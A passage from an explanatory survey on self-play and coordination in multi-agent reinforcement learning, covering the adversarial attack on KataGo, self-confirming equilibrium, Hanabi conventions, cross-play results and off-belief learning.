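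One result shows a lag directly, although it concerns the model itself and not an opponent. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of their own behaviour, which made the models better at predicting themselves but also changed how they behaved. Llama-3.3-70B changed the most, and its self-description after training partly matched its earlier behaviour. Gemma-4-31B hardly changed, so its self-description remained accurate.

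Neither experiment tests whether a model assumes that its opponent is its predecessor. To test this, a model could predict the moves of an unnamed opponent, and the predictions could be compared with the recorded play of its predecessor, its current version and several unrelated models. If the predictions matched the predecessor best even when the opponent was a different model, the model would be expecting a new opponent to play like an old one. Blandfort and Pawar's method of comparing each model's answers with every model's behaviour could be used for this test almost unchanged, if the developer has kept the predecessor.

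## Situations that self-play never reaches

Training an agent against more past versions of itself adds opponents, but it doesn't necessarily add new situations. The versions may all share a habit, such as never building a certain shape on the board, so no game between them contains that shape. An agent trained on those games can be right about every situation it has seen and still misjudge one that an unfamiliar opponent creates in their first game.

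### Errors that cost nothing in training

A state is a situation in which the agent must act or predict. Both sides influence which states come up. If the learner follows policy π and its opponents come from the training mixture *p*, let *d*<sub>π,p</sub>(*s*) be the share of training states that are equal to *s*. Let ℓ<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) be the error, between 0 and 1, that a network with parameters θ makes in that state. The training loss is then

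$$L_{\text{train}}(\theta)=\sum_s d_{\pi,p}(s)\,\ell_\theta(s).$$

After release, the agent faces a different population *q* instead of *p*, and the same network's average error is the sum of *d*<sub>π,q</sub>(*s*) ℓ<sub>θ</sub>(*s*) over all states *s*. A state that never occurs in training, like a firm opening for an agent trained only on soft ones, has zero weight in the training loss, so errors there don't increase that loss.

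Rare states are almost as much of a problem. Suppose a network is completely wrong in 0.1 percent of training states and perfect in all others. Its average error in training is 0.001. If a new opponent can force those states half the time, the average error rises to 0.5. More generally,

$$L_{\text{deploy}}(\theta)\le\left(\max_s\frac{d_{\pi,q}(s)}{d_{\pi,p}(s)}\right)L_{\text{train}}(\theta).$$

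In the example, the ratio is 500, and 500 times 0.001 is 0.5. If play against the new opponent reaches even one state that never occurred in training, the ratio is infinite, and a low training loss no longer guarantees a low loss against that opponent.

Adding random moves to the training games has limited benefit. If a state requires five particular unusual moves from the opponent, and a training opponent makes each of them with probability 1/20, the full sequence comes up on average once in 3.2 million attempts, whereas an opponent aiming for that state will play all five moves deliberately.

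### Self-confirming equilibrium

The game theorists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine described a stable outcome of this kind, called self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's policy is a best response to its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs match everything the player observes. But the player can still be wrong about how others would respond to moves that nobody makes.

Li, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Confirming Transformer for Belief-Conditioned Adaptation in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the definition to games in which each player sees only part of the state. In simplified notation, player *i* has policy π<sub>i</sub>, score *R<sub>i</sub>* and belief μ<sub>i</sub> about the other players' policy π<sub>−i</sub>. The two conditions are

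$$\pi_i\in\arg\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}\left[R_i\mid\pi,\mu_i\right],$$

$$\mu_i(\cdot\mid h)=\pi_{-i}(\cdot\mid h)\quad\text{for every history } h \text{ with } P(h\mid\pi_i,\pi_{-i})>0.$$

Nash equilibrium requires the second condition at every history, including those that never occur. Every Nash equilibrium is therefore self-confirming, but the reverse does not hold.

In a version of the bargaining game without openings, suppose the learner always demands 50 because it expects the opponent to refuse 80. The opponent would in fact accept 80, since 20 points are better than none. The opponent accepts 50 every time, as the learner predicted, so the learner never sees evidence against its belief. This is a self-confirming equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the learner could gain 30 points by demanding 80. If the opponent would refuse 80, the same play would be a Nash equilibrium.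 The games look identical in both cases, so the learner can't find out which case it is in by playing more games of the same kind.

Robinson's theorem doesn't rule this out for zero-sum games, because it assumes that each player computes a best response over the whole game. A learning algorithm estimates its best response from the games it has sampled, so two copies of an agent can settle into habits that neither of them ever tests.

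### The attack on KataGo

Go is a zero-sum game with a vast number of positions. Players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture a connected group of enemy stones by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu released in 2019, learned the game through self-play. Its network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and a search then plays out possible continuations. The number of visits measures how much the program searches before each move.

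Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. This adversary began with a random network and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves. A self-play program such as Ataraxos uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies during search, but the adversary predicted them with KataGo's network, which the researchers could query without seeing its weights. Because a random player loses nearly every game, they trained the adversary against weak early checkpoints of KataGo first and later ones afterward, then gave KataGo more search.

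The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer Go rules used in training. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

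They repeated the attack against the patched program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training compute, and found a very different weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that loops back on itself, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99 percent for most of the game, and often drops only one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, far more than it needs to beat the best humans, the adversary won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware, KataGo still lost 72 percent of 50 games.

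Amateurs can beat the adversary at Go. The adversary also defeated a KataGo checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through training, so the rest of self-play had not removed the weakness. Adding old checkpoints to the opponent pool would probably not have helped, because none of them played like the adversary.

Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but an amateur-level player should win practically none. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies. Human players transferred the attack much more successfully. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. He even won after giving the bot nine extra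 stones at the start. By comparison, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, took two extra stones in a July 2026 match against KataGo and won 2–1, winning the deciding game with solid territorial play, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

KataGo's mistake is mainly about the position, since the looped group is in danger whoever the opponent is. The opponent determines how often such positions arise. In the discussion of *Go has been un-solved*, Wu estimated that large loops in which the group is not already safe for other reasons probably occur naturally in less than 0.1 percent of games. The adversary creates them in nearly every game.

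### Three defences

Wu first responded by training KataGo on more loops. From December 2022, 0.08 percent of its self-play games started with the attack under way, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. But after further training against the improved networks, the adversary won 47 percent of games in which KataGo used 4,096 visits.

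*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In the first of these two, the researchers spent nine rounds alternating between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. In the second, they replaced the convolutional network, which passes information between neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained this program from scratch on its own games until it could play at the level of top humans when using 32,768 visits.

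The team then trained new attackers against each defended program. The results depend heavily on how much the defender searches. *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary of the work, gives the win rate at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network.

| Defended program | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 4,096 | 65% |
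| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Loop, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Loop | 65,536 | 78% |

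In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier board positions then stops it from capturing back. Training this attacker took 6 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

No defence withstood every new attacker, but the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker hardly ever won once the nine-round program searched more, whereas the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attacker takes little compute. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers from earlier rounds and lost only to those that continued to adapt.

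More recent evidence is mostly about ordinary playing strength. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu says that KataGo now evaluates the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". On 29 July 2026, KataGo received its first official support for transformer networks, which its developers describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. On 25 August they announced that self-play would soon switch to them. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained attackers. The earlier vision transformer's failure is a reason not to assume that the new networks are safe, although they differ from it in strength and have trained on examples of loops.

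### Too little variety, or a weakness of the network

One explanation is that self-play supplies too few examples of loops. This fits Wu's estimate that they appear in less than 0.1 percent of games. It also fits what happened after loops were added to KataGo's training games, when its predictions for many such positions changed dramatically within two months. Tseng and colleagues also consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent identical in strength and reasoning may discourage exploration.

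The gift attack supports the same conclusion. In the discussion of *Beyond the Board*, Wu notes that the repetition rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions. When he changed the rule in the positions that the attack exploits, the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decided the result. The network had apparently learned to ignore a rule that almost never matters.

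The other explanation is that the network learns the wrong method for judging groups and would keep it even with more varied opponents. Wu suspected that a convolutional network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works for a group with ends, but in a loop the totals can keep circulating, so the network counts the same liberties several times. In support of this, he found that KataGo's mistake usually disappears when one breaks the loop but keeps the other important features of the position. Posting as lightvector in *Ars Technica article about go*, he added that looped groups often survive anyway, so even the few natural examples do not always penalise the faulty count.

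The vision transformer's defeat is evidence against convolution being the cause of the vulnerability, but neural networks in general could still be the cause. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem. They also cite a hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network that was more robust than a convolutional network but still vulnerable.

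The nine-round experiment is weaker evidence for the second explanation than it first seems. Loops were no longer rare, since 18 percent of games were against an attacker that used them, but the examples had little variety because each attacker had settled on its own variant of the loop. Wu lists many features that change how such a fight should go, including the size of the loop, the number of liberties on each side and whether the group inside can survive. Even ten features with two values each would give 1,024 combinations, and nine attackers cover few of them.

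A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* suggested that both explanations could be true. A network that cannot recognise loops in general might learn to avoid them in one corner of the board, then forget this while learning about the next. Tseng and colleagues did not see that kind of forgetting. Their defenders still beat all the earlier attackers, probably because the training data included games from every round. But the defenders could not apply the lesson to a new variant, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

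The evidence best fits a combination of two causes. KataGo did not learn to judge loops because they are rare in self-play, and every repair has been partial because what it learns generalises poorly. More varied opponents should help, but only if they cover the variants faster than an attacker can find new ones. This could take a lot of computing power, since the attackers in the nine-round experiment used 18 times as much as the defenders. A more direct test would be to train a network on many kinds of computer-generated loop and see how it judges kinds left out of its training.

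### Learning from recorded games

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent doesn't play during training. It learns from a fixed dataset of recorded games, usually because live practice would be expensive or dangerous. The training loss has the same form as before, but it now weights states by how often the recorded players reached them together. If the player in the learner's seat always demanded 50, the dataset contains no information about how the opponent would have answered a demand of 80, and adding more games between the same two policies would not provide any.

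Gaps in recorded games are in one respect harder to close than gaps in self-play, because the learner cannot try a new action and see how the opponent responds. Many offline methods therefore keep the learner close to the actions in the data. This limits the damage from its own untested moves, but a new opponent can still take the game into unrecorded states.

Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a simulated chase in which three slow predators pursue a faster prey. They trained a transformer to imitate recordings of expert predators, then tested it against prey that mixed the recorded policy with random moves. The more random the prey became, the lower the predators scored. The original expert policies scored lower still.

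Their self-confirming transformer first predicts the prey's next action and then uses the prediction to choose the predators' actions. Its training loss penalises wrong predictions of the prey's recorded actions and departures from the predators' recorded actions, which Li and colleagues assume to be best responses to the recorded prey. These two penalties correspond to the two conditions of self-confirming equilibrium. In most tests with unfamiliar prey, the self-confirming transformer scored higher than the same kind of transformer without the prediction step.

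However, the training checks these predictions only on recorded histories, so the improvement against unfamiliar prey depends on how well the network generalises. One of the test opponents also stays where it starts. Even if the model predicts this correctly, recordings of chases after a fleeing prey may contain no example of the best way to approach one that stands still.

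## Conventions that only copies share, and training that avoids them

An agent can misread a new partner even in familiar positions. The partner makes a move the agent has seen thousands of times, and the agent infers a meaning the partner didn't intend. This happens most in cooperative games, where copies that train together do better when they agree on what their moves mean. Such an agreement is a convention, a shared way of acting or signalling that works only if both sides follow it.

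### How a hint comes to mean "play this card"

Researchers usually study conventions with Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing outwards, so players see their partner's hand but not their own. The team must play each colour in order from 1 to 5 and scores one point per card, up to 25. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or uses one of eight hint tokens to point out all the partner's cards of one colour or one rank. The team loses one of its three lives if a player plays a card that isn't next in its colour, and it scores zero if it loses all three.

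Suppose a player sees no green cards in the partner's hand, and the partner opens the game by pointing to one of the player's cards as green. By the rules, this proves only that the card is one of the ten green cards in the deck. Three of those are 1s, the only rank that fits at this stage, so playing the card succeeds with probability 0.3. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, call this kind of knowledge grounded, because it holds whatever the partner's habits are. In a team whose members name a colour only when the card is playable, the same hint makes success certain. The difference comes from the partner's policy, which enters Bayes' rule as the last factor:

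$$P(\text{card}\mid\text{hint})\;\propto\;P(\text{card})\,P(\text{hint}\mid\text{card},\pi_{\text{partner}}).$$

This factor is the same for all ten green cards if the partner names colours without regard to rank, so it cancels. If the partner is a copy that follows the convention, the factor is zero for every green card except the 1s, so an agent that has trained only with such copies will play the card immediately. When a new partner was just reporting a colour, the agent loses a life seven times out of ten.

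This convention develops during training without anyone programming it. Early on, one copy may by chance name colours slightly more often when the card is playable. The other copy then scores better by playing cards after a colour hint, which makes naming the colours of playable cards more rewarding. In another run, the same process may start with ranks. Hu and colleagues note that the meanings vary unpredictably between runs, and that conventions can build on each other. For example, once a hint means "play this card", a player can signal that something else is more urgent by not playing it.

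### The cross-play matrix

Cross-play means pairing agents from separate training runs, to see whether they work with strangers. If *J<sub>ij</sub>* is the average score when run *i* supplies the first player and run *j* the second, the scores for *n* runs form a matrix. The diagonal holds the self-play scores and the other cells hold the cross-play scores:

$$\text{SP}=\frac1n\sum_i J_{ii},\qquad \text{XP}=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}J_{ij}.$$

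The gap SP − XP measures how much of the score depends on having a partner from the same run.

Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob tries to guess which it is. Alice can leave a light off or switch it on, with no penalty for either. She can also remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, which loses the team 5 points, or end the game for 1 point. A correct guess earns the team 10 points, and a wrong one loses 10. Bob can also decline to guess, which earns 0.5. Four training runs might all learn to use the light, with "on" meaning dog in runs A and B and cat in runs C and D.

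| Alice from | Bob from A | Bob from B | Bob from C | Bob from D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| B | 10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| C | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |
| D | −10 | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is a perfect 10, but the cross-play score is −3.3 because only one of the three partners each Alice did not train with is compatible with her. Agents that removed the barrier would score 5 in every cell. When Hu and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play, they found the same checkerboard pattern, with about half the pairings at +10 and the rest at −10.

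In Hanabi, agents trained by self-play can lose nearly all of their score when they play with each other instead of with copies of themselves. Hu and colleagues tested 12 agents trained with the Simplified Action Decoder, a self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points with themselves and 2.52 with each other.

### Recent results on both sides

In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared two ways of training agents to play Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen and deliver soup. One was MAPPO, a standard algorithm for training teams. The other was Disco103, a learning rule that an earlier project had discovered automatically by training on single-player games. After about 262,000 steps, MAPPO agents scored 18.5 with the teammate they had trained with and 3.0 on average across ten unfamiliar partners. Disco103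 agents scored 2.8 with their training teammate and 10.0 with the unfamiliar partners. With the unfamiliar partners, MAPPO agents spent 28 percent of the time colliding with or blocking the other cook, compared with 13 percent for Disco103 agents. Before training, both figures were about 10 percent.

However, the comparison makes Disco103 look better than it is. Before training, the two kinds of agent scored about 12.8 and 13.3 with the same ten partners. Both became worse partners for strangers as they learned, and Disco103's score only fell less. Two of the ten partners follow a script and can make soup alone. With those two, untrained agents scored about 64, presumably because they seldom got in the way, while trained Disco103 agents scored 47 and trained MAPPO agents 11. The averages imply that both methods scored below 1 with the other eight partners, with MAPPO slightly ahead. MAPPO's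 teams evidently developed habits that obstruct strangers. There is little sign that Disco103 agents cooperate with strangers, and their score of 2.8 with their own teammates suggests they had hardly learned to cook.

Self-play in simulated traffic gave the opposite result. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) first trained a policy to imitate human drivers in one city. They then trained copies of it together on another city's map, with a penalty for straying from the imitation policy (the anchor policy). The researchers repeated this five times for each of three pairs of cities and tested all 25 pairings of the resulting agents. One set of agents trained for Singapore reached their destinations in 94.3 percent of cases, both with copies and with agents from other runs. The two rates never differed by more than half a percentage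 point at any of the 48 checkpoints tested.

Wang and colleagues credit the cross-play result to the shared human starting point and the penalty. This is plausible, but every agent in the cross-play test had both, so agents may just have little reason to develop private conventions in traffic. The agents succeeded less often among recorded human cars, which Wang and colleagues attribute to lost conventions, such as merging on the assumption that the other car will give way. But a recorded car cannot react to anyone, so an agent without private conventions would probably also do worse.

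Language models can play Hanabi without being trained on it. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning*, Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) formed teams of two to five players from two 2025 models, Grok-3-mini and o4-mini. Teams of only Grok-3-mini averaged 14.9 points, and teams of only o4-mini averaged 11.3. Teams with one Grok-3-mini player and the rest o4-mini scored in between, as expected if skill matters and private meanings do not. Ramesh and colleagues call the evidence preliminary because it concerns a single pair of models. The scores are also low enough that the teams may have had few conventions to clash. Their rules were also milder, since a team that lost all its lives kept its points.

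### Programs written to work with strangers

*Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 30 November 2026) studies zero-shot coordination, which means working with an unfamiliar partner without any practice together. A coding agent, a language model with tools for editing and running code, had two hours to write a program that plays a cooperative game. It had no access to the independently written partners that the program would later meet. The agent could test its program against a copy of that program or, as Claude Fable 5.1 did, write stand-in partners to test it against. The researchers told the agent to aim for the highest expected score with independently written partners and warned it against private conventions that work only when both sides run the same program. Each run started in an empty workspace with differently worded instructions and had no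 access to other runs' work.

Chirra and colleagues compared six such programs per model with published results for trained neural networks. Overcooked V2 is a version of the kitchen game designed to test coordination, and the figures below are averages over its six layouts. Yokai is a cooperative card game that tests memory and inference, played here with nine cards and perfect memory.

| Method | Overcooked V2, self-play | Overcooked V2, cross-play | Yokai, self-play | Yokai, cross-play |
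|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 171 | −17 | 7.5 | 1.6 |
| Other-play | 142 | 15 | 6.6 | 4.8 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 179 | 170 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 185 | 176 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

(Other-play is a training method that discourages conventions based on interchangeable features of a game, such as which colour is which.)

Programs by different models also worked together, and the pairing of GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1 did best. Some gaps remained, such as on one layout where programs by Claude Opus 5 scored 209 when paired with copies of themselves but 120 when paired with other programs by the same model.

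The models might have known these games from their training text. When asked, both Claude models named all six Overcooked V2 layouts, but GPT-6 Astra named none, and no model could reconstruct a layout exactly. On two new layouts that Chirra and colleagues designed, GPT-6 Astra's programs scored 74 and 81 in self-play and 66 and 77 in cross-play. Agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 90 and 80 in self-play but only 31 and 36 in cross-play. Memorised solutions therefore explain little of the result. The models may still have learned from similar text a general sense of how a sensible partner would behave, much like the one people rely on when they cooperate with strangers, and this may explain much of the result.

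In another experiment, Chirra and colleagues asked the same models to maximise the self-play score instead of working well with strangers. More capable models then wrote programs with higher self-play scores but also larger gaps between self-play and cross-play. When the goal was to work with strangers, more capable models achieved higher cross-play scores. The rule for choosing the final program changed along with the goal, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the goal's effect. But it suggests that strong learners develop private conventions when their only goal is to do well with themselves.

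### What makes private conventions likely

In the pet game, if the partner shares Alice's code for the light with probability *q*, signalling earns 10*q* − 10(1 − *q*) = 20*q* − 10 on average, while removing the barrier earns 5. Signalling is better only if *q* exceeds 0.75. In self-play, once the copies have settled on a code, *q* is 1 in every training game, so training favours signalling. When agents from separate training runs are paired, *q* is about one half, and signalling earns nothing on average.

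The risk is therefore higher when players can pass on hidden information only through their moves. It is also higher when several codes are equally good, since nothing then steers separate runs to the same one. Hanabi has both features. Training also raises the risk when its signal comes only from copies that change together.

Separate training runs are less likely to develop incompatible codes when they have a common reason to choose the same one. The driving agents shared a human starting point, and the language models shared much of their training text. Other-play removes some of the arbitrary choices by randomly relabelling interchangeable features during training, so that a code such as "red means play the oldest card" stops working even between copies. However, the developer has to list these features in advance, and the method doesn't remove arbitrary choices between features that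 are not interchangeable. In Hanabi, other-play agents usually settle on rank hints to mean "play this card", although colour hints could work too.

### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues' method, off-belief learning, changes how an agent interprets its partner's moves. To value an action, an agent must assume how its partner chose its past moves, which determines what those moves reveal, and how the partner will act from now on. In self-play, the current policy supplies both assumptions. In off-belief learning, the agent interprets past moves as if a fixed policy π<sub>0</sub> had made them, but plans as if everyone will follow π<sub>1</sub>, the policy it is learning.

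Let *h* again be the agent's history, and τ a complete trajectory, hidden cards included. The belief *B*<sub>π<sub>0</sub></sub>(τ | *h*) is the probability of τ given *h* if all players had followed π<sub>0</sub> so far. The value of being at *h* is then

$$V^{\pi_0\to\pi_1}(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\cdot\mid h)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right],$$

where *V*<sup>π<sub>1</sub></sup>(τ) is the score to expect if everyone follows π<sub>1</sub> from τ onwards. The value of a particular action *a* is

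$$Q(h,a)=\sum_{\tau}B_{\pi_0}(\tau\mid h)\left[R(\tau,a)+\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau'\mid\tau,a)\,V^{\pi_1}(\tau')\right],$$

where *R* is the immediate reward and τ′ is the trajectory after the action. The policy chooses better actions more often, to a degree set by a temperature *T*:

$$\pi_1(a\mid h)=\frac{e^{Q(h,a)/T}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(h,a')/T}}.$$

The usual first choice for π<sub>0</sub> is a policy that picks moves at random. A random player doesn't choose its hints for a reason, so the agent believes only what the rules guarantee. It gives the green card from the opening example a 0.3 probability of being playable, however often colour hints have pointed to playable cards in training. Hints are still useful because a card named as green is green, and a partner that plans well will use that fact.

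In the pet game, Bob learns nothing from the light, because an Alice who acts at random would switch it on as often for a cat as for a dog. He declines to guess, so signalling is worth 0.5, while ending the game is worth 1. If Alice removes the barrier, Bob sees the pet and guesses correctly, for a total of 5, so she removes it. The agents learned this in all ten runs by Hu and colleagues.

Separating past from future play matters here. An older approach, *k*-level reasoning, trains a best response to a partner assumed to play randomly in both. If Bob chooses at random among his three options, his turn is worth 0.17 on average, so Alice does not give up 5 for the barrier and instead ends the game for 1. At the next level, the *k*-level agents adopted arbitrary codes for the light.

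Hu and colleagues prove that π<sub>0</sub> and a temperature above zero together determine exactly one π<sub>1</sub>. The proof works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the value of each action depends only on the rewards and on the belief under π<sub>0</sub>. Both are fixed, so the formula gives a single answer. At the move before it, the values depend on the same fixed belief and on the last move, which is now settled, and so on back to the start. Off-belief learning should therefore reach the same policy whatever random numbers a run starts from, and cross-play scores should equal self-play scores. The argument fails for self-play training because the beliefs depend on the policy being learned, so several combinations of policy and belief can be consistent.

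The theorem requires players to take turns. Suppose two players choose between two options at the same time and score a point if they match. There are no past moves to reinterpret, so off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could settle on either option. Developers can have the players choose in turn and hide the first choice from the second player, but the resulting policy may depend on which player goes first.

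### Training with imagined hands

Computing the beliefs exactly is impossible in a game the size of Hanabi, so Hu and colleagues use a learned belief model. Letting π<sub>0</sub> play the first part of each game and π<sub>1</sub> the rest would be simple, but π<sub>0</sub> plays randomly and would almost never reach the positions that good players reach.

1. Random players play many games. A network learns from these games to predict a player's own hand, card by card, from what that player has seen.
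2. The learning policy π<sub>1</sub> plays a game with itself. At each turn, the belief model samples a hand that the player could be holding if the earlier moves had been random. The program makes a copy of the game with this hand in place of the real one, which gives a fictitious state.
3. In the copy, the player takes its chosen action and the partner responds with π<sub>1</sub>.
4. The rewards from these two moves, plus the estimated value of the player's next turn, become the target for *Q*(*h*, *a*). The real game then continues with the real cards.

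In the opening example, the real card may always be a green 1, because π<sub>1</sub> happens to name colours only for playable cards. The belief model still samples an unplayable green card seven times out of ten. In those copies, playing the card loses a life, so the agent never learns that "green" means "play".

According to Hu and colleagues, ordinary self-play agents would still develop conventions if they were given the grounded beliefs as an extra input, and the beliefs would lose their meaning.

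### Levels that assume their predecessor on purpose

Grounded play wastes information, because sensible players do not give hints at random. The method can therefore be repeated, with level 2 using the level 1 policy as its π<sub>0</sub>, level 3 using the level 2 policy, and so on. A level 2 agent interprets moves as if they came from a level 1 player, who shares useful facts and takes good actions when it can. If its partner passes up a move that looks good, the agent infers that the partner can see a reason against it.

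Agents at each level thus assume that their partner is from the level below, the same error that agents can make by accident after training against old checkpoints. The assumption is false even in self-play, where both agents are at the same level. But agents from every run share it, so they can still interpret each other's actions. If the policy eventually stops changing from one level to the next, the assumption becomes true, and Hu and colleagues prove that the policy is then close to an equilibrium.

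They tested the method in two-player Hanabi with five runs per level and 5,000 games per pairing. The last three columns show scores with partners from other methods. Rank Bot is one of the other-play agents and mostly uses rank hints. Colour Bot received extra reward for colour hints early in training. Clone Bot imitates human players from an online games site.

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play | Rank Bot | Colour Bot | Clone Bot |
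|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.18 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| *k*-level reasoning | 16.97 | 17.17 | 14.80 | 12.36 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 | 16.54 |
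| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

Level 1 shows how far a team can get without conventions, which is almost 21 points out of 25. More than 60 percent of the cards it played were ones whose colour and rank the player knew for certain. By level 4, self-play scores matched other-play, while the cross-play gap was only 0.34 points. (Other-play's 22.81 with Rank Bot says little, since that partner came from the same method.)

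The table also shows that a unique solution does not ensure good play with other kinds of partners. Level 4 agents understood each other almost perfectly, but they scored only 16.76 with the agent that imitates human players, and they did worse than level 2 agents with Rank Bot. The higher levels have conventions that are predictable from the method, but a partner trained in another way need not share them.

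In practice, the solution is only approximately unique. Even in the pet game, separate runs began to differ at higher levels, because some states occur rarely and each level amplifies errors from the level below.

### When the belief model meets unfamiliar states

The belief model also has a distribution shift. It learns from games between players at one level, but players at the next level use it in their own games. The shift is largest at the start, since random players lose their lives quickly and score close to zero, while level 1 agents play long games and score about 20 points. The model must therefore predict hands in late-game positions it has hardly seen. Cui, Hu and colleagues measured the harm and proposed two corrections in *Off-Team Learning* (2022).

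Cui and colleagues used a version of Hanabi with two lives instead of three, which makes random games even shorter. They then counted how often the belief model produced a hand consistent with what both players already knew. The usual software rejects impossible hands. When they switched off this check, the share of turns with a valid hand fell to 83 percent during level 1 training.

Training the belief model on the next level's games would bring the private meanings back, because the real hands in those games reflect the next level's habits and the model would learn those habits. The first correction, off-team belief learning, instead takes only the situations from the next level and keeps the lower level's interpretation. Here π<sub>T</sub> is the policy whose moves the model should interpret, and π<sub>b</sub> is the policy that produces the new situations.

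1. π<sub>b</sub> plays a real game up to some turn.
2. The current belief model samples a hidden hand that fits what the player has seen, as if π<sub>T</sub> had played so far.
3. In a copy of the game with this hand, π<sub>T</sub> makes the next move. The resulting view and hidden hand become a training example.
4. The real game continues with π<sub>b</sub>'s move, and the process repeats.

So the belief at each turn builds on the one from the turn before. In the experiments, half of the belief model's training games used this procedure and half used the ordinary one. The share of valid hands rose to more than 99.5 percent. Cross-play scores improved at every level, and most at the levels where impossible hands could disrupt training.

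| Level | Ordinary, check on | Corrected, check on | Ordinary, check off | Corrected, check off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

The second correction, off-team off-belief learning, trains the policy itself on a wider range of states. The learner plays one seat, and a different policy, such as one from a neighbouring level, plays the other. The learner updates only on its own turns, using imagined hands as before. It still interprets every past move as if π<sub>T</sub> had made it, so it practises in the states that the other policy creates without learning that policy's private signals.

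In ordinary three-life Hanabi, this correction mainly prevented a late decline. The cross-play score without it peaked at 24.10 at level 3 and fell to 23.99 at level 5. The score reached 24.24 with the correction, or 24.30 if the belief model also trained on the wider range of games.

Cui and colleagues added 3,200 recorded games by the intended partner, but the gains with partners from other methods were small. The average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot, and both improvements are only about one and a half times their standard error. The agent caused the loss of all three lives about a quarter less often with each partner, which suggests that some of its misreadings came from unfamiliar states. Most of the shortfall remained, and better coverage of states cannot remove it if the partner means something different by the same hint.

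Cui and colleagues describe both procedures as rough heuristics that do not converge to the exact solution. The first also relies on π<sub>T</sub> to make sensible moves in situations that π<sub>T</sub> would rarely reach itself.

### Partners who follow human conventions

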